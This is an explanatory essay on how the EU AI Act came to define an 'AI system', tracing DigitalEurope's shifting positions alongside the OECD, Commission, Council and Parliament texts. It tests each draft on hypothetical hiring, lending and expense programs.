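# DigitalEurope's position on the definition of artificial intelligence in the EU AI Act

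## DigitalEurope and the definitions of AI it supported before the AI Act

DigitalEurope is a Brussels trade association that represents the digital technology industry before EU institutions. Since 2020 it has taken part in the debate over the definition of an "AI system" in what is now Article 3(1) of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. The definition determines which software the Act covers. Before the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, DigitalEurope had backed two existing definitions. One came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, and the other from a group of experts advising the Commission.

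### Members and role

According to DigitalEurope's *About us* page, its membership represents more than 45,000 businesses and includes 109 corporations and 41 national trade associations, so most of the businesses must belong through a national association rather than directly. The association's 2020 membership list includes the technology companies Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and SAP. It also includes Airbus, Bosch and Siemens, the drug companies Bayer and Roche, and HSBC and Visa. The national associations include Bitkom and ZVEI from Germany, Agoria from Belgium and techUK, along with bodies from Switzerland, Turkey and Ukraine.

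DigitalEurope represents many firms that do not think of themselves as AI companies. Makers of factory machines and medical devices put software into products that EU safety law already covers, and banks run many kinds of software, both old and new. A wide definition of AI could bring programs these members have used for years under AI regulation.

DigitalEurope also belonged to the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG, "the expert group" from here on). The Commission set up the group in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines and policy and investment recommendations (Smuha, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). It picked 52 experts (EU Monitor, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, 2018), including Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, DigitalEurope's Director-General. DigitalEurope's *AI Ethics guidelines*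 (2019) names Bonefeld-Dahl as co-rapporteur, or joint lead, for the guidelines' assessment list. In June 2019 DigitalEurope reported that she had the same role for the recommendations' chapter on governance and regulation. Neither role covered the definition of AI, so there is no reason to treat Bonefeld-Dahl as its author, but DigitalEurope was a member of the group whose definition it later endorsed.

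### What the definition decides

The AI Act's rules on AI systems apply only to software that meets the definition in Article 3(1), however much harm other software could do. (Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, such as the large models behind chatbots.) Software that meets the definition may still be subject to almost no duties, because most of the Act's duties depend on what people use a system for.

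The Act bans a short list of practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and regulates high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs outside safety checks under existing EU law, as many medical devices do, or if its use appears on a list of sensitive purposes that includes recruitment and credit scoring. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible, among other things. Lighter transparency duties apply to systems such as chatbots, whose users must be told that they are dealing with a machine. Other systems that meet the Act's definition of AI face almost no obligations, though the 2024 text required all providers and professional users of AI systems to see that their staff know enough about AI.

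Three small programs help to show where the definition makes a difference. Imagine that one employer runs all of them in its hiring department:

- The **trained ranker** scores job applications with a model that learned from the firm's past hiring decisions.
- The **checklist** applies rules that the personnel staff wrote by hand. An applicant without a driving licence is out, and each year of experience earns ten points.
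- The **running average** forecasts next month's number of applications as the mean of the last twelve months.

The trained ranker is AI by any ordinary definition, and recruitment is on the high-risk list, so the full set of duties applies to it. The running average isn't used to assess people, and almost no duties would apply to it even if it were classed as an AI system.

The checklist is the hard case. If it counts as an AI system, its supplier has much the same duties as the supplier of the trained ranker, but otherwise it has none under the Act. The best argument for a wide definition is that a rejected applicant has lost the same job either way. But anyone can read the checklist's rules and see why it rejected someone. The problems that made lawmakers want a special law for AI, such as opaque reasoning and bias learned from data, are mostly absent, and ordinary discrimination law still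 applies.

### The two definitions of 2019

The OECD definition comes from the OECD's *Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which ministers adopted on 22 May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It is a recommendation, so it binds nobody. The expert group had published its own definition a few weeks earlier, alongside its ethics guidelines. Set side by side, the two texts contain these elements:

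| Element | OECD definition (2019) | Expert group definition (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "a machine-based system" | software, possibly with hardware, "designed by humans" |
| Goal | "human-defined objectives" | "a complex goal" |
| Input | no mention | data through which the system perceives its environment |
| Processing | no mention | interpreting the data, then reasoning on the knowledge or processing the information in it |
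| Output | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | a choice of "the best action(s) to take" |
| Effect | influence on "real or virtual environments" | action "in the physical or digital dimension" |
| Autonomy | "varying levels of autonomy" | no mention |
| Adaptation | no mention | possible, not required |
| Technique | none | "symbolic rules" or "a numeric model" |

The OECD definition describes AI almost entirely by what it does. People set an objective, the machine produces something useful for that objective, and the result has some influence on the world. The definition does not specify how the machine produces the result. It mentions autonomy, the degree to which a system acts without human involvement, but sets no minimum level, so autonomy does not exclude any system.

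A definition that names no techniques does not become outdated when the techniques change, which suits a text that governments want to keep for years. It also gives regulators very little basis for excluding ordinary software. Read literally, the definition covers all three hiring programs. The checklist makes recommendations and decisions, and the running average makes predictions that influence a real environment once the employer plans staffing around them.

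The OECD's *What is AI?*, written after the organisation revised its definition in 2023, explains that member countries chose to define an "AI system" because it is more tangible than "AI" in general. It says there is "no clear red line" between AI and other software, only a continuum of features. It also counts systems built from human knowledge, with no learning at all, as AI, and gives IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Engineers gave Deep Blue the rules of chess, which let it make legal moves, but its good moves came largely from its ability to reason about how a game might continue.

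The expert group's working draft, *A definition of AI* (AI HLEG, 2018), described AI by how a system works internally. It expanded a short description from an earlier Commission paper around perception, reasoning and action, using a floor-cleaning system as an example. A camera takes a picture, which the system receives as a string of zeros and ones. The system interprets the picture as a clean or dirty floor, reasons about what to do, and sends a signal that starts a vacuum cleaner or leaves it off. A basic system repeats these steps, while a learning system also checks how well its last action worked and changes its rules or methods accordingly.

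The drafters, who had not been asked for a legal test, called their account a "very crude oversimplification" and meant it as a shared understanding for the group's own documents.

Between that draft and the version of April 2019, the group added a sentence directly relevant to the checklist, which says that AI systems "can either use symbolic rules or learn a numeric model". A symbolic rule is an explicit instruction that a person can read, such as "if the light is red, stop". A numeric model is a set of numbers that a program has adjusted to fit examples, which is how the trained ranker works. The draft had already listed planning, search, optimisation and knowledge representation alongside machine learning as techniques of AI, but the final wording included rule-based systems in the definition itself.

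This definition classifies the three programs differently from the OECD's. It covers the trained ranker. It probably excludes the running average, since forecasting one number is hardly a complex goal and the program chooses no action. The checklist's hand-written rules don't exclude it, because the definition accepts that technique. But it is debatable whether the checklist pursues a "complex goal" or reasons about anything, and a supplier would argue that it does not. Deep Blue and the checklist both run on rules that people wrote, and the definition distinguishes them only by loose words like "complex".

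In *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Samoili, López Cobo and colleagues (2020) at the Commission's science service compared definitions from 55 policy, research and market documents and found most of them vague. They took the expert group's definition as the starting point for their own monitoring work because it covered more aspects of AI than the rest. But they also judged it highly technical and suggested simpler definitions for purposes such as business surveys. Such a technical definition would also be awkward for a small company that has to decide whether a law applies to it.

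### The response to the White Paper

In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper to consult on how the EU might regulate AI. DigitalEurope (2020) replied on 12 June with a 31-page paper, which spends about one page on the definition of AI.

DigitalEurope acknowledged that a meaningful definition of AI is hard to write because people have applied the name to so many technologies over the decades. It wanted a definition that came out of wide discussion with those affected and, "where possible", matched what global partners used. It quoted the OECD definition as an example, and also supported the expert group's definition because it was a member of that group. The paper's summary calls both "clear definitions", but the body says that "Neither definition is likely to be perfect", because the technology and people's idea of what counts as AI will change.

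DigitalEurope supported the two texts in principle. It did not choose between them, although they differ on important points, and it did not propose wording for a law. It also did not comment on the sentence about symbolic rules, which is a little surprising because its own earlier description of AI was narrower. In a set of policy recommendations, DigitalEurope (2018) had described AI as advanced processing "with some degree of self-learning and reasoning" and had remarked that algorithms as such were nothing new. The checklist does not fit the 2018 description because it does not learn, but it does count as AI under the OECD text that DigitalEurope endorsed in 2020.

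The most likely explanation is that in 2020 the association expected the high-risk category, rather than the definition of AI, to limit the law's scope. The White Paper would have reserved new obligations for high-risk AI, which it identified by a sensitive sector together with a risky use within that sector. DigitalEurope largely agreed with this approach and focused on tightening it. It asked the Commission to consider the probability of harm as well as its severity, and to give the particular use priority over the sector. It also pointed out that the White Paper's criteria were circular, because AI counted as high-risk if, among other things, significant risks were likely to arise. If the high-risk category is small and precise, a broad definition of AI does limited damage, since most systems that meet the definition face no new obligations.

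Another argument in the paper is consistent with a broad definition. DigitalEurope asked for rules that were technology-neutral where possible, and warned that rules aimed at one technology could push firms towards worse tools that were easier to get past a regulator. A law that covered the trained ranker and ignored the checklist would create that incentive. DigitalEurope did not draw this conclusion itself, and it soon became less favourable to broad definitions. In August 2021, DigitalEurope (2021) called the definition in the Commission's proposal "too wide".

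### What a shared definition is worth to a company

DigitalEurope has wanted alignment with global partners for longer than it has supported any particular text. In 2020, it said that alignment would let organisations inside and outside Europe understand the scope of the rules. The practical benefit is clearest for a firm that sells the checklist in Germany, Canada and Japan.

If each of the three places defines AI differently, the firm needs three legal opinions on the same program and has to revisit them whenever an update changes how the program works. The opinions may conflict, for example by classifying the checklist as an AI system in Germany but as ordinary software in Japan. The firm can then keep separate records and contract terms for each market, or treat the product as AI everywhere and pay for compliance that some markets don't require. With a common definition, the firm does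 the analysis once and can keep a single inventory of its AI systems. A technical standard written for one market is also more likely to fit another.

Within the EU, most of this benefit doesn't depend on the OECD's wording, because a regulation applies the same text in every member state. International wording mainly helps firms that trade across the EU's outer border, as many of DigitalEurope's corporate members do. EU lawmakers later accepted the general case for it, citing legal certainty and international convergence in Recital 12 of the final Act as reasons for staying close to the work of international organisations.

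But a common definition settles only whether a system counts as AI. The firm may learn that its checklist is an AI system in all three countries and still face different duties in each. Courts and regulators can also interpret the same definition differently, especially if it is vague. The OECD notes that its definition does not pre-empt any government's regulatory choices, and that applying it in a specific context may require additional criteria to narrow it. A legislator who adds such criteria gives up some of the uniformity DigitalEurope wanted, because the criteria will be local.

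## The objection to the Commission's 2021 definition and its list of techniques

The European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act, COM(2021) 206, on 21 April 2021. The proposed definition of an AI system took much of its wording from the OECD but added a list of programming techniques. DigitalEurope objected mostly to that list, which put ordinary statistics and hand-written logic alongside machine learning.

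### The two tests in Article 3(1)

Under Article 3(1), software had to meet two conditions to count as an AI system. It had to be developed with at least one of the techniques listed in Annex I, and it had to be able to generate, for "a given set of human-defined objectives", outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its surroundings.

The output test excludes very little. People write nearly all software for some purpose, and even a spreadsheet that projects next year's budget produces a prediction. So the techniques list had to do most of the work of separating AI from everything else. The European Commission divided it into three groups:

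- Machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit data. The entry includes learning from examples with known answers, finding patterns without them, learning by trial and reward, and deep learning.
- Logic- and knowledge-based approaches, in which a program applies stated facts and rules. Among the examples are expert systems, which imitate a specialist by following rules drawn from the specialist's knowledge, and "inference and deductive engines", which derive conclusions from such rules.
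- "Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods". Bayesian estimation revises a probability as evidence comes in. Search methods work through possible options, as a route planner does, and optimisation methods look for the best value of something, such as the cheapest delivery schedule.

These entries are whole fields rather than particular methods, and none has a minimum level of complexity, so even computing an average counts as a statistical approach.

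Article 4 let the Commission amend the list through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission wanted a "single future-proof definition of AI", and this power let it add techniques similar to those already listed as the market and technology changed. A company's program could therefore come under the law even if its code had not changed. However, the list was already so broad that the Commission would probably have had little need to add to it.

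### Three programs under the 2021 text

The hiring department's programs all serve one employer's personnel work. To test a list of techniques, it helps to have programs that differ in both method and use:

- The **expense rules** approve employees' expense claims by following instructions that the accounts staff wrote by hand, such as "pay any meal under 40 euros that comes with a receipt".
- The **loan scorer** estimates the chance that an applicant will fail to repay. It uses logistic regression, a statistical method that adds up weighted facts about a person and converts the total into a probability.
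- The **trained ranker** is the hiring program from before, now specified as a neural network. It passes each job application through layers of simple calculations.

The expense rules pass the output test because approving a claim is a decision that moves money. The technique test is less clear. If the developers used a rules engine, a ready-made component that applies rules stored separately from the program, the software easily fits the logic-based group. If they wrote the same rules as twenty lines of ordinary code, a lawyer could argue that this is just programming, because almost every program contains if-then instructions. Both versions would pay the same claims, and a literal reading of "logic-based" covers both.

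The loan scorer is easier to classify. Suppose the lender's past loans produce this formula, with income in thousands of euros:

z = −1 + 0.8 × (missed payments) − 0.02 × (annual income)

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An applicant who earns 50,000 euros and has missed one payment gets z = −1.2, a 23% chance of default. With three missed payments, the same applicant gets z = 0.4, a 60% chance. Anyone can see how much each fact contributed. This is a statistical approach, but it is also machine learning, because the lender found the weights by fitting them to examples with known outcomes. The definition would therefore still have covered the loan scorer if statistical approaches had been removed from the list.

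The trained ranker is a clear example of machine learning. The obligations of each program's supplier then depended on the proposal's Annex III, which listed high-risk uses.

| Program | Group in the techniques list | AI system in the 2021 text? | High-risk use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expense rules | logic-based | probably | no |
| Loan scorer | statistical, and machine learning | yes | yes, creditworthiness |
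| Trained ranker | machine learning | yes | yes, recruitment |

The European Commission, however, exempted credit scoring systems that small providers put into service for their own use, so a small lender that built its own scorer would not have had to meet the high-risk duties. The expense rules could have become high-risk if the employer used rejected claims to judge its staff, since Annex III included systems for monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour.

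The running average was an AI system that carried almost no duties. The checklist used the same kind of technique as the expense rules, but it faced the full set of high-risk duties because it filtered job applications.

### DigitalEurope's paper of August 2021

DigitalEurope published its initial findings on the proposal on 6 August 2021. Its three short paragraphs on the definition begin by calling it "too wide", because it covered many applications that "pose no major concerns around data, opaqueness, safety and reliability". This implies that the legal definition of AI should follow the problems that made people want a law. The expense rules illustrate this argument well because, like the checklist, they need no training data and anyone can read them.

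The paper quoted the techniques list in a shortened form that combined the logic-based and statistical groups and omitted machine learning, to which it raised no objection. DigitalEurope called the remaining methods rather "basic" algorithms and said that treating them as AI "dramatically increases the scope of the legislation". "Basic" is a fair description of calculating an average, but less so of search, which Deep Blue used to beat the world chess champion.

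DigitalEurope also objected that the definition would create legal uncertainty, because companies would have to assess whether software that people don't usually call AI might still fall within the law. It suggested, as "one potential solution", that the definition refer only to techniques that may pose a high risk "due to their evolving nature or other aspects of their functioning".

This suggestion is the weakest part of the passage. If "evolving" means that a system keeps learning while in use, then a trained ranker whose numbers stay fixed after training does not evolve, and only the vague phrase about "other aspects" would cover it. The loan scorer would probably be excluded because it is fixed and easy to read, even though lenders would be using it for a purpose on the high-risk list. The suggestion also fits poorly with the next paragraph, where DigitalEurope praised the proposal for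 focusing on the "actual purpose of the AI system's use". A definition limited to risky techniques would have made regulation depend on a system's method as well as its purpose. It would also have been a rule aimed at one technology, and the association had warned in 2020 that such rules distort firms' choice of tools.

The paper does not mention the OECD definition, which DigitalEurope had cited as an example fourteen months earlier. The paper's warning against "divergence from global standards and norms" was about technical standards.

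In the paper, DigitalEurope also promised "an in-depth analysis with concrete recommendations at a later stage". DigitalEurope and its national member associations made four recommendations to the member states in their December *Joint Statement* (2022). In a paper for the final negotiations, DigitalEurope (2023) reviewed the rival drafts and asked for a "focused" definition aligned with international frameworks, this time naming the OECD.

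### Was the definition too wide?

If the OECD definition was acceptable in 2020, it is hard to see how the Commission's could be too wide in 2021. The output test repeated most of the OECD's wording. The Commission added "content" to the outputs, but it also added the techniques list, and an extra condition can only narrow a definition. The Commission also wrote "software" where the OECD had written "machine-based system". Italy warned, in its comments in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), that a definition limited to software might miss AI built into hardware.

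DigitalEurope could reply that the same breadth matters more in a law than in a recommendation. The OECD text lists no techniques, so a company can argue that ordinary statistics is not what people mean by AI, but a law that names "statistical approaches" rules out that argument. The proposal also set fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover for most breaches.

DigitalEurope's objection to logic-based methods is harder to reconcile with its earlier position, since the expert group definition it supported in 2020 accepts symbolic rules. That definition requires a "complex goal", which would probably exclude the expense rules. But in 2021 DigitalEurope objected to the inclusion of these methods in the list and did not ask for a complexity threshold.

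The Commission's main defence was that the proposal imposed regulatory burdens only where an AI system was likely to pose high risks, with "only very limited transparency obligations" for the rest. On this view, counting the running average as AI looks silly but does no harm. *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, described the proposal as a hybrid approach that combined a broad definition with defined categories and use cases.

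Another argument for a broad definition is that simple methods can do serious damage when people use them for important decisions. If past lending was unfair to people from certain districts, the loan scorer's one-line formula will repeat that unfairness when it includes the applicant's postcode. Even averaging can cause harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, calculated supposed welfare debts by spreading people's annual income evenly over the year's fortnights, even for people with irregular work. The government later agreed to refund some 470,000 debts. Annex III included systems that public authorities use to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" benefits, so a similar European system would have had a good chance of counting as high-risk with statistics in the techniques list, but its supplier could have said it wasn't AI if statistics had been left out.

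The same problem affects the bans. The proposal prohibited certain kinds of social scoring by public authorities, and an authority can run such a scheme with a table of points that officials wrote by hand. A definition confined to evolving or opaque techniques would have left the handwritten scheme legal under the Act.

AI law may still be the wrong way to regulate simple programs. Robodebt was unlawful under existing Australian law, and lawmakers worried about automated decisions could regulate them directly, whatever the technology. But once the EU had put its safeguards in an AI law, narrowing the definition meant withdrawing them from people whose cases a simple program decides.

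### The cost of checking

DigitalEurope's best answer is that a company has to pay for the assessment even if it turns out to have no duties. A manufacturer that spends two hours assessing each of its 2,000 programs needs 4,000 hours, more than two years of one person's work, and it has to keep the results up to date. Most of that effort would go on software like the expense rules. The burden would be heaviest for small firms without a legal department.

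The Commission could partly answer this objection by pointing out that a company can check how its software is used first, which takes minutes. If approving expenses is not on the high-risk list, and the program has no contact with the public and does nothing the law bans, the company doesn't need to decide whether the expense rules are an expert system. The harder question about technique arises only for software with a sensitive use, and a broad list answers it quickly because nearly everything is on it. DigitalEurope's complaint that the list creates uncertainty is therefore weaker than its complaint that the list is too broad. A test based on a technique's "evolving nature" would have covered fewer programs but led to more disputes over whether a particular program was covered.

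Checking the use first works only if the list of uses is clear. DigitalEurope doubted that the list was clear, saying that "management and operation of critical infrastructure" could include office management software with AI features. This example is not convincing, because the phrase is partly a heading, and the entry beneath it covered only safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

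DigitalEurope had a much stronger example in medical devices. Their risk category depended on the Act's list of EU product safety laws (Annex II in the proposal, Annex I in the final Act), not on Annex III. So for a heart monitor that needs an outside safety check and raises an alarm when the patient's average pulse climbs too high, the definition of AI alone could decide whether a second set of heavy duties applied. DigitalEurope warned that "almost all medical device software" might become high-risk, although the EU's medical device rules already set detailed requirements and some of the new ones might conflict with them.

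The Commission's assurance that a broad scope adds little burden does not hold for these products. Siemens Healthineers, Philips and ResMed were members of DigitalEurope at the time, and its objection makes more sense for them than for an employer that uses a few rules to check meal receipts. Unfortunately, the paper made this point under overlap with other legislation and did not connect it to the list of techniques.

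### Other positions in 2021

Other industry groups agreed that the definition was too broad, but their proposed changes would have treated the loan scorer differently. ETNO and GSMA, two associations of telecoms operators, warned in their *ETNO-GSMA position paper on European Commission proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* that the definition could "erroneously include all software". They said that statistics and Bayesian estimation are used in both machine learning and normal data processing, and wanted these methods to count as AI only where they "extract decisions from data in an automated way". A loan scorer that rejects applicants by itself would then count as AI, while one that gives a loan officer a score might not.

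ETNO and GSMA also objected to the Commission's power to keep expanding the list, a point that DigitalEurope's passage on the definition did not raise. They asked for public consultation and an announced timetable before any change. They also suggested treating method as one factor in deciding whether a use is high-risk, because self-learning systems could pose more risk than predictive statistics. This is close to DigitalEurope's idea, but it leaves the judgement about risk to the high-risk classification, where it is easier to weigh the method against the system's purpose.

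DOT Europe (2021), which represents online companies, wanted to exclude "purely statistical or linear programming systems". Linear programming finds the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest way to load a fleet of lorries. The exclusion would give the supplier of the loan scorer a good argument that the law did not apply to it at all, unless regulators treated the scorer's fitted weights as machine learning.

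In *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* (2021), the employers' confederation BusinessEurope proposed replacing the Commission's definition with the expert group's. That definition could still cover the loan scorer because it accepts numeric models, though the supplier could dispute whether scoring loans is a complex goal. BusinessEurope also said that the definition should focus on systems that act "with some degree of autonomy", a phrase that comes from the Commission's own 2018 description, not from the group's final definition.

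Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) made the economic case against the definition in *Report on the definition of 'AI' in the EU AI Regulation*. They called it "so sweeping that it would regulate a broad array of software", at significant cost. That is true of medical devices and credit scoring, but they wrongly treat software outside the high-risk category as heavily regulated just because it meets the definition.

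Open enthusiasm for the list was less common. Minimize Regret's *Everything is an AI Technique* (2021), a blog post from the week after Annex I appeared, interpreted the three groups of techniques much as the industry did but approved of their breadth: "It includes everything, and that's great!" By November, the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, a research briefing for its members, was reporting that stakeholders and experts wanted the definition revised.

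## How OECD-based wording replaced the list of techniques, 2022 to 2024

The Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states vote on laws, deleted the Commission's list of techniques in December 2022 but kept two families of techniques in the definition itself. In June 2023 the European Parliament removed techniques from the definition entirely. The definition in the final Act of 2024 has almost the same wording as one that the OECD revised in November 2023, during the negotiations. DigitalEurope got much of what it wanted, but it wrote little about the definition in these years, and several governments and industry groups were asking for similar changes.

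### The Council's text of December 2022

Some governments disliked the proposed definition from the start. In comments from November 2021, Denmark asked for a "clearer and narrower definition of AI" and complained that the Commission's version included "common statistical systems" that had existed for decades. It wanted the definition to mention autonomy and a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the front of an EU law) to say that software applying "codified rules" is not AI. It also doubted that the Commission should be able to change such a basic part of the law by itself. Italy suggested the phrase "based on machine learning or self-running algorithms", although "self-running" could describe almost any program.

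Slovenia, France and Czechia each chaired the Council for six months while it worked on the AI Act. Several member states found the French version of the definition "too broad and ambiguous", according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers*. The Czech Presidency narrowed it, and ministers adopted the narrower version on 6 December 2022.

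The new wording appears in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). An AI system had to operate "with elements of autonomy" and infer "how to achieve a given set of objectives" using machine learning or "logic- and knowledge based approaches". The Council deleted Annex I, including its separate group for statistics, search and optimisation.

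The deletion was a smaller win for the critics of "basic" algorithms than it appears, because the Council put much of the deleted group back in a recital. It listed logistic regression, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods as examples of machine learning. The loan scorer was therefore still an AI system, and the Council now explicitly named its method, logistic regression. The main statistical programs no longer covered were those that don't learn from data, such as the running average.

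In another recital, the Council also excluded systems that use "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", which is close to what Denmark had requested. The expense rules fit this description well. But the Council kept expert systems in the definition, and people write the rules for those too, so the difference must lie in what the software does with the rules. A simple program applies each rule as written, while an expert system can combine rules to reach a conclusion that nobody wrote down.

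The distinction is sensible, but the Council blurred it by including "matching" as well as "chaining" in its examples of how an expert system reasons. The expense rules work by matching a claim against a list of conditions.

### DigitalEurope's statements before the final negotiations

DigitalEurope and its national associations published their joint statement on 5 December 2022, the day before the ministers' vote. DigitalEurope credited the three presidencies with increasing legal certainty for businesses. The statement's four recommendations covered testing the rules with companies, dividing responsibilities between firms, overlap with other product laws, and cooperation between national authorities.

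The definition had probably become a lower priority because the Council had already narrowed it, though DigitalEurope did not say so. Other groups explicitly welcomed the narrowing. BusinessEurope called the Council's "focused definition" highly positive and welcomed its reference to autonomy. AmCham EU's *AI Act updated position* (2022), written for American companies in Europe, praised the Czech efforts to "tighten the definition and align it with the OECD's".

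DigitalEurope's *Sandboxing the AI Act* raised the definition again in June 2023. The research firm Savanta had interviewed nine start-ups and small companies that March and April, and the report lists an "extensive and vague" definition among their concerns. Anna-Greta Tsahkna of Timbeter, an Estonian company, said that "a lot classifies as AI when you read the AI Act". In its recommendations, DigitalEurope asked for more clarity on scope and for international alignment on terminology, but did not propose a definition.

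These interviews are weak evidence that the definition was too wide. About two-thirds of the participants had only a basic knowledge of the proposal, and DigitalEurope warned that nine firms were not a representative sample. It had also chosen companies that build AI, whereas a maker of accounting software or simple medical devices would have had more to say about being covered by an AI law by accident. One participant, Martin Kambla, also of Timbeter, even saw an advantage in official recognition, because he thought some form of standardisation could help investors tell which start-ups were really working on AI.

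### Parliament's text and the October 2023 paper

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. In the European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023), an AI system is a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that can generate outputs for "explicit or implicit objectives". The definition did not require a system to use any particular technique or to make inferences. In a recital, Parliament said the definition should separate AI from simpler software, but it did not exclude handwritten rules. It warned that "comparably simpler techniques" such as knowledge-based approaches and decision trees could also create legal gaps that the Act needed to address.

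The alignment with the OECD was already deliberate. The day before the vote, Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act, told colleagues that the definition was "aligned with that of the OECD and other partners such as the US" (European Parliament debate record, *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle*, 2023).

Parliament, the Council and the Commission then had to agree on a single text in negotiations called a trilogue. They held the first meeting immediately after Parliament's vote, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023).

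DigitalEurope compared the two positions four months later, on 16 October, in *AI Act trilogues* (2023), which has only two short paragraphs on the definition. In the first, DigitalEurope asks for alignment with the OECD and with NIST, the US standards agency, to help with international standards and access to foreign markets. These were nearly the same request, because NIST had adapted the definition in its 2023 risk management framework partly from the OECD's.

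DigitalEurope recommended combining Parliament's and the Council's texts. It found Parliament's wording "more in line with international best practices", but thought the Council's was better at separating AI from "merely advanced software systems" because it explicitly mentioned autonomy and system-generated outputs.

DigitalEurope's preference for the Council's text makes sense, but its reason does not, because Parliament's definition also mentions autonomy and the outputs a system generates. The Council's text was narrower because it required inference, limited the techniques and excluded handwritten rules, none of which DigitalEurope mentioned. "Elements of autonomy" may be slightly stricter than "varying levels of autonomy", but neither phrase does much to distinguish AI from ordinary software. The expense rules, for example, can approve claims without supervision, which makes them more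 autonomous than a neural network that only advises a doctor.

### The OECD revision and the final definition

The OECD adopted its revised definition on 8 November 2023, about three weeks after DigitalEurope's paper. It dropped the requirement that people define a system's objectives, and it added inference and adaptiveness, the capacity to change after deployment. The negotiators reached a political agreement in December, and the European Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024. The main differences between the four texts are as follows:

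| Element | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | OECD, November 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | two families, in the definition | none in the definition | none | none in Article 3(1); two families in Recital 12 |
| Autonomy | "elements of autonomy" | "varying levels of autonomy" | systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | "varying levels of autonomy" |
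| Inference | "infers how to achieve a given set of objectives" | not in the definition | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | same words as the OECD |
| Adaptiveness | not in the definition | not in the definition | varies between systems | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |
| Handwritten rules | excluded in a recital | no exclusion | no exclusion | excluded in Recital 12 |

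The final Article 3(1) is nearly a copy of the OECD's text. The EU moved autonomy and adaptiveness into the main sentence, but the word "may" means a system does not have to be adaptive. A ranking model whose parameters never change after training is still an AI system. Lawmakers therefore did not adopt DigitalEurope's 2021 idea of limiting the definition to techniques that are risky because of their "evolving nature" or other features.

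It is hard to tell whether the EU borrowed wording from the OECD or the OECD from the EU. The Council used "infers" eleven months before the OECD adopted its revision, and Parliament used "explicit or implicit objectives" five months before. But OECD experts had discussed inference in earlier technical work, and most EU countries are OECD members, so the drafters probably influenced each other. By the end of 2023, aligning with the OECD partly meant adopting phrases that were already in the EU's drafts.

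### Why alignment did not make the definition narrow

DigitalEurope wanted a definition that was "focused" and aligned with the OECD's. AmCham EU also treated tightening the definition and aligning it with the OECD's as parts of the same improvement. In *AI Act, fourteen organisations from industry sector call on European Parliament*, Mangin reported that groups including carmakers, retailers and software companies had made a similar request for a definition that was in line with OECD work and excluded "non-AI tools".

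These aims can conflict. The OECD wants a definition that many countries can accept, so it has kept its definition broad. A country that follows it closely will therefore include some programs that industry would call ordinary software. For example, Parliament's text was closer to the OECD's 2019 definition than the other EU position was, and it was also broader.

In the final Act, the narrowing depends mostly on the word "infers", as Recital 12 explains it. The recital describes inference partly as the process of obtaining outputs, which by itself would include almost any program. But it also refers to a system's ability "to derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data", and says that inference goes beyond "basic data processing" by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling. It names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as the techniques that make inference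 possible, so lawmakers kept these techniques as a guide to the definition's meaning after removing them from its text.

Recital 12 also keeps, almost word for word, the Council's statement that the definition should not cover systems based on "the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". For companies with a lot of older software, this is the most important part of the final text.

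The exclusion in Recital 12 is less secure than one in Article 3(1) would have been. The EU's Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret a law, but it has repeatedly held that they have no binding force of their own and cannot override the law's articles. A company that relies on the exclusion has to argue that its software does not "infer" and cite Recital 12 as support. The lawmakers could have put the exclusion in the article, but then the definition would have differed visibly from the OECD's.

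The arrangement is also less uniform than international firms wanted. If another country adopts the OECD's wording without anything like Recital 12, its regulator could decide that the checklist infers its recommendations from an applicant's data, while a European regulator could decide that the checklist only applies handwritten rules.

### The three programs under the final text

Of the three test programs, only the expense rules clearly benefit from the changes:

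| Program | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expense rules | probably AI | probably not AI | probably AI | probably not AI |
| Loan scorer | AI | AI | AI | very likely AI |
| Trained ranker | AI | AI | AI | AI |

The expense rules are a good example of what Recital 12 leaves out, because the accounts staff wrote every rule and the program carries them out. Under the 2021 text, putting the rules into a rules engine made the program more clearly an AI system. Under the final text, the engine should make no difference if it only checks claims against the rules. That could change if the engine links rules together, for example to work out that a dinner abroad with a client counts as travel, that this trip has gone over budget and that a manager must therefore approve the claim. A regulator could call that inference from "encoded knowledge",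 which Recital 12 includes.

The **loan scorer** is harder to exclude. Its formula is simple, but the lender derived the weights from past loans, so the scorer fits the description of a model derived from data. The supplier's best argument is that adding up a few weighted facts is basic data processing, which is weak under the Act's wording. The Commission's later guidelines gave suppliers of simple statistical models stronger grounds for exclusion.

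Whether a formula counts as an AI system can depend on where its weights came from. If a loan officer had written the same formula by hand, it would give every applicant the same score, but it would probably not be an AI system, because a person defined all of its rules.

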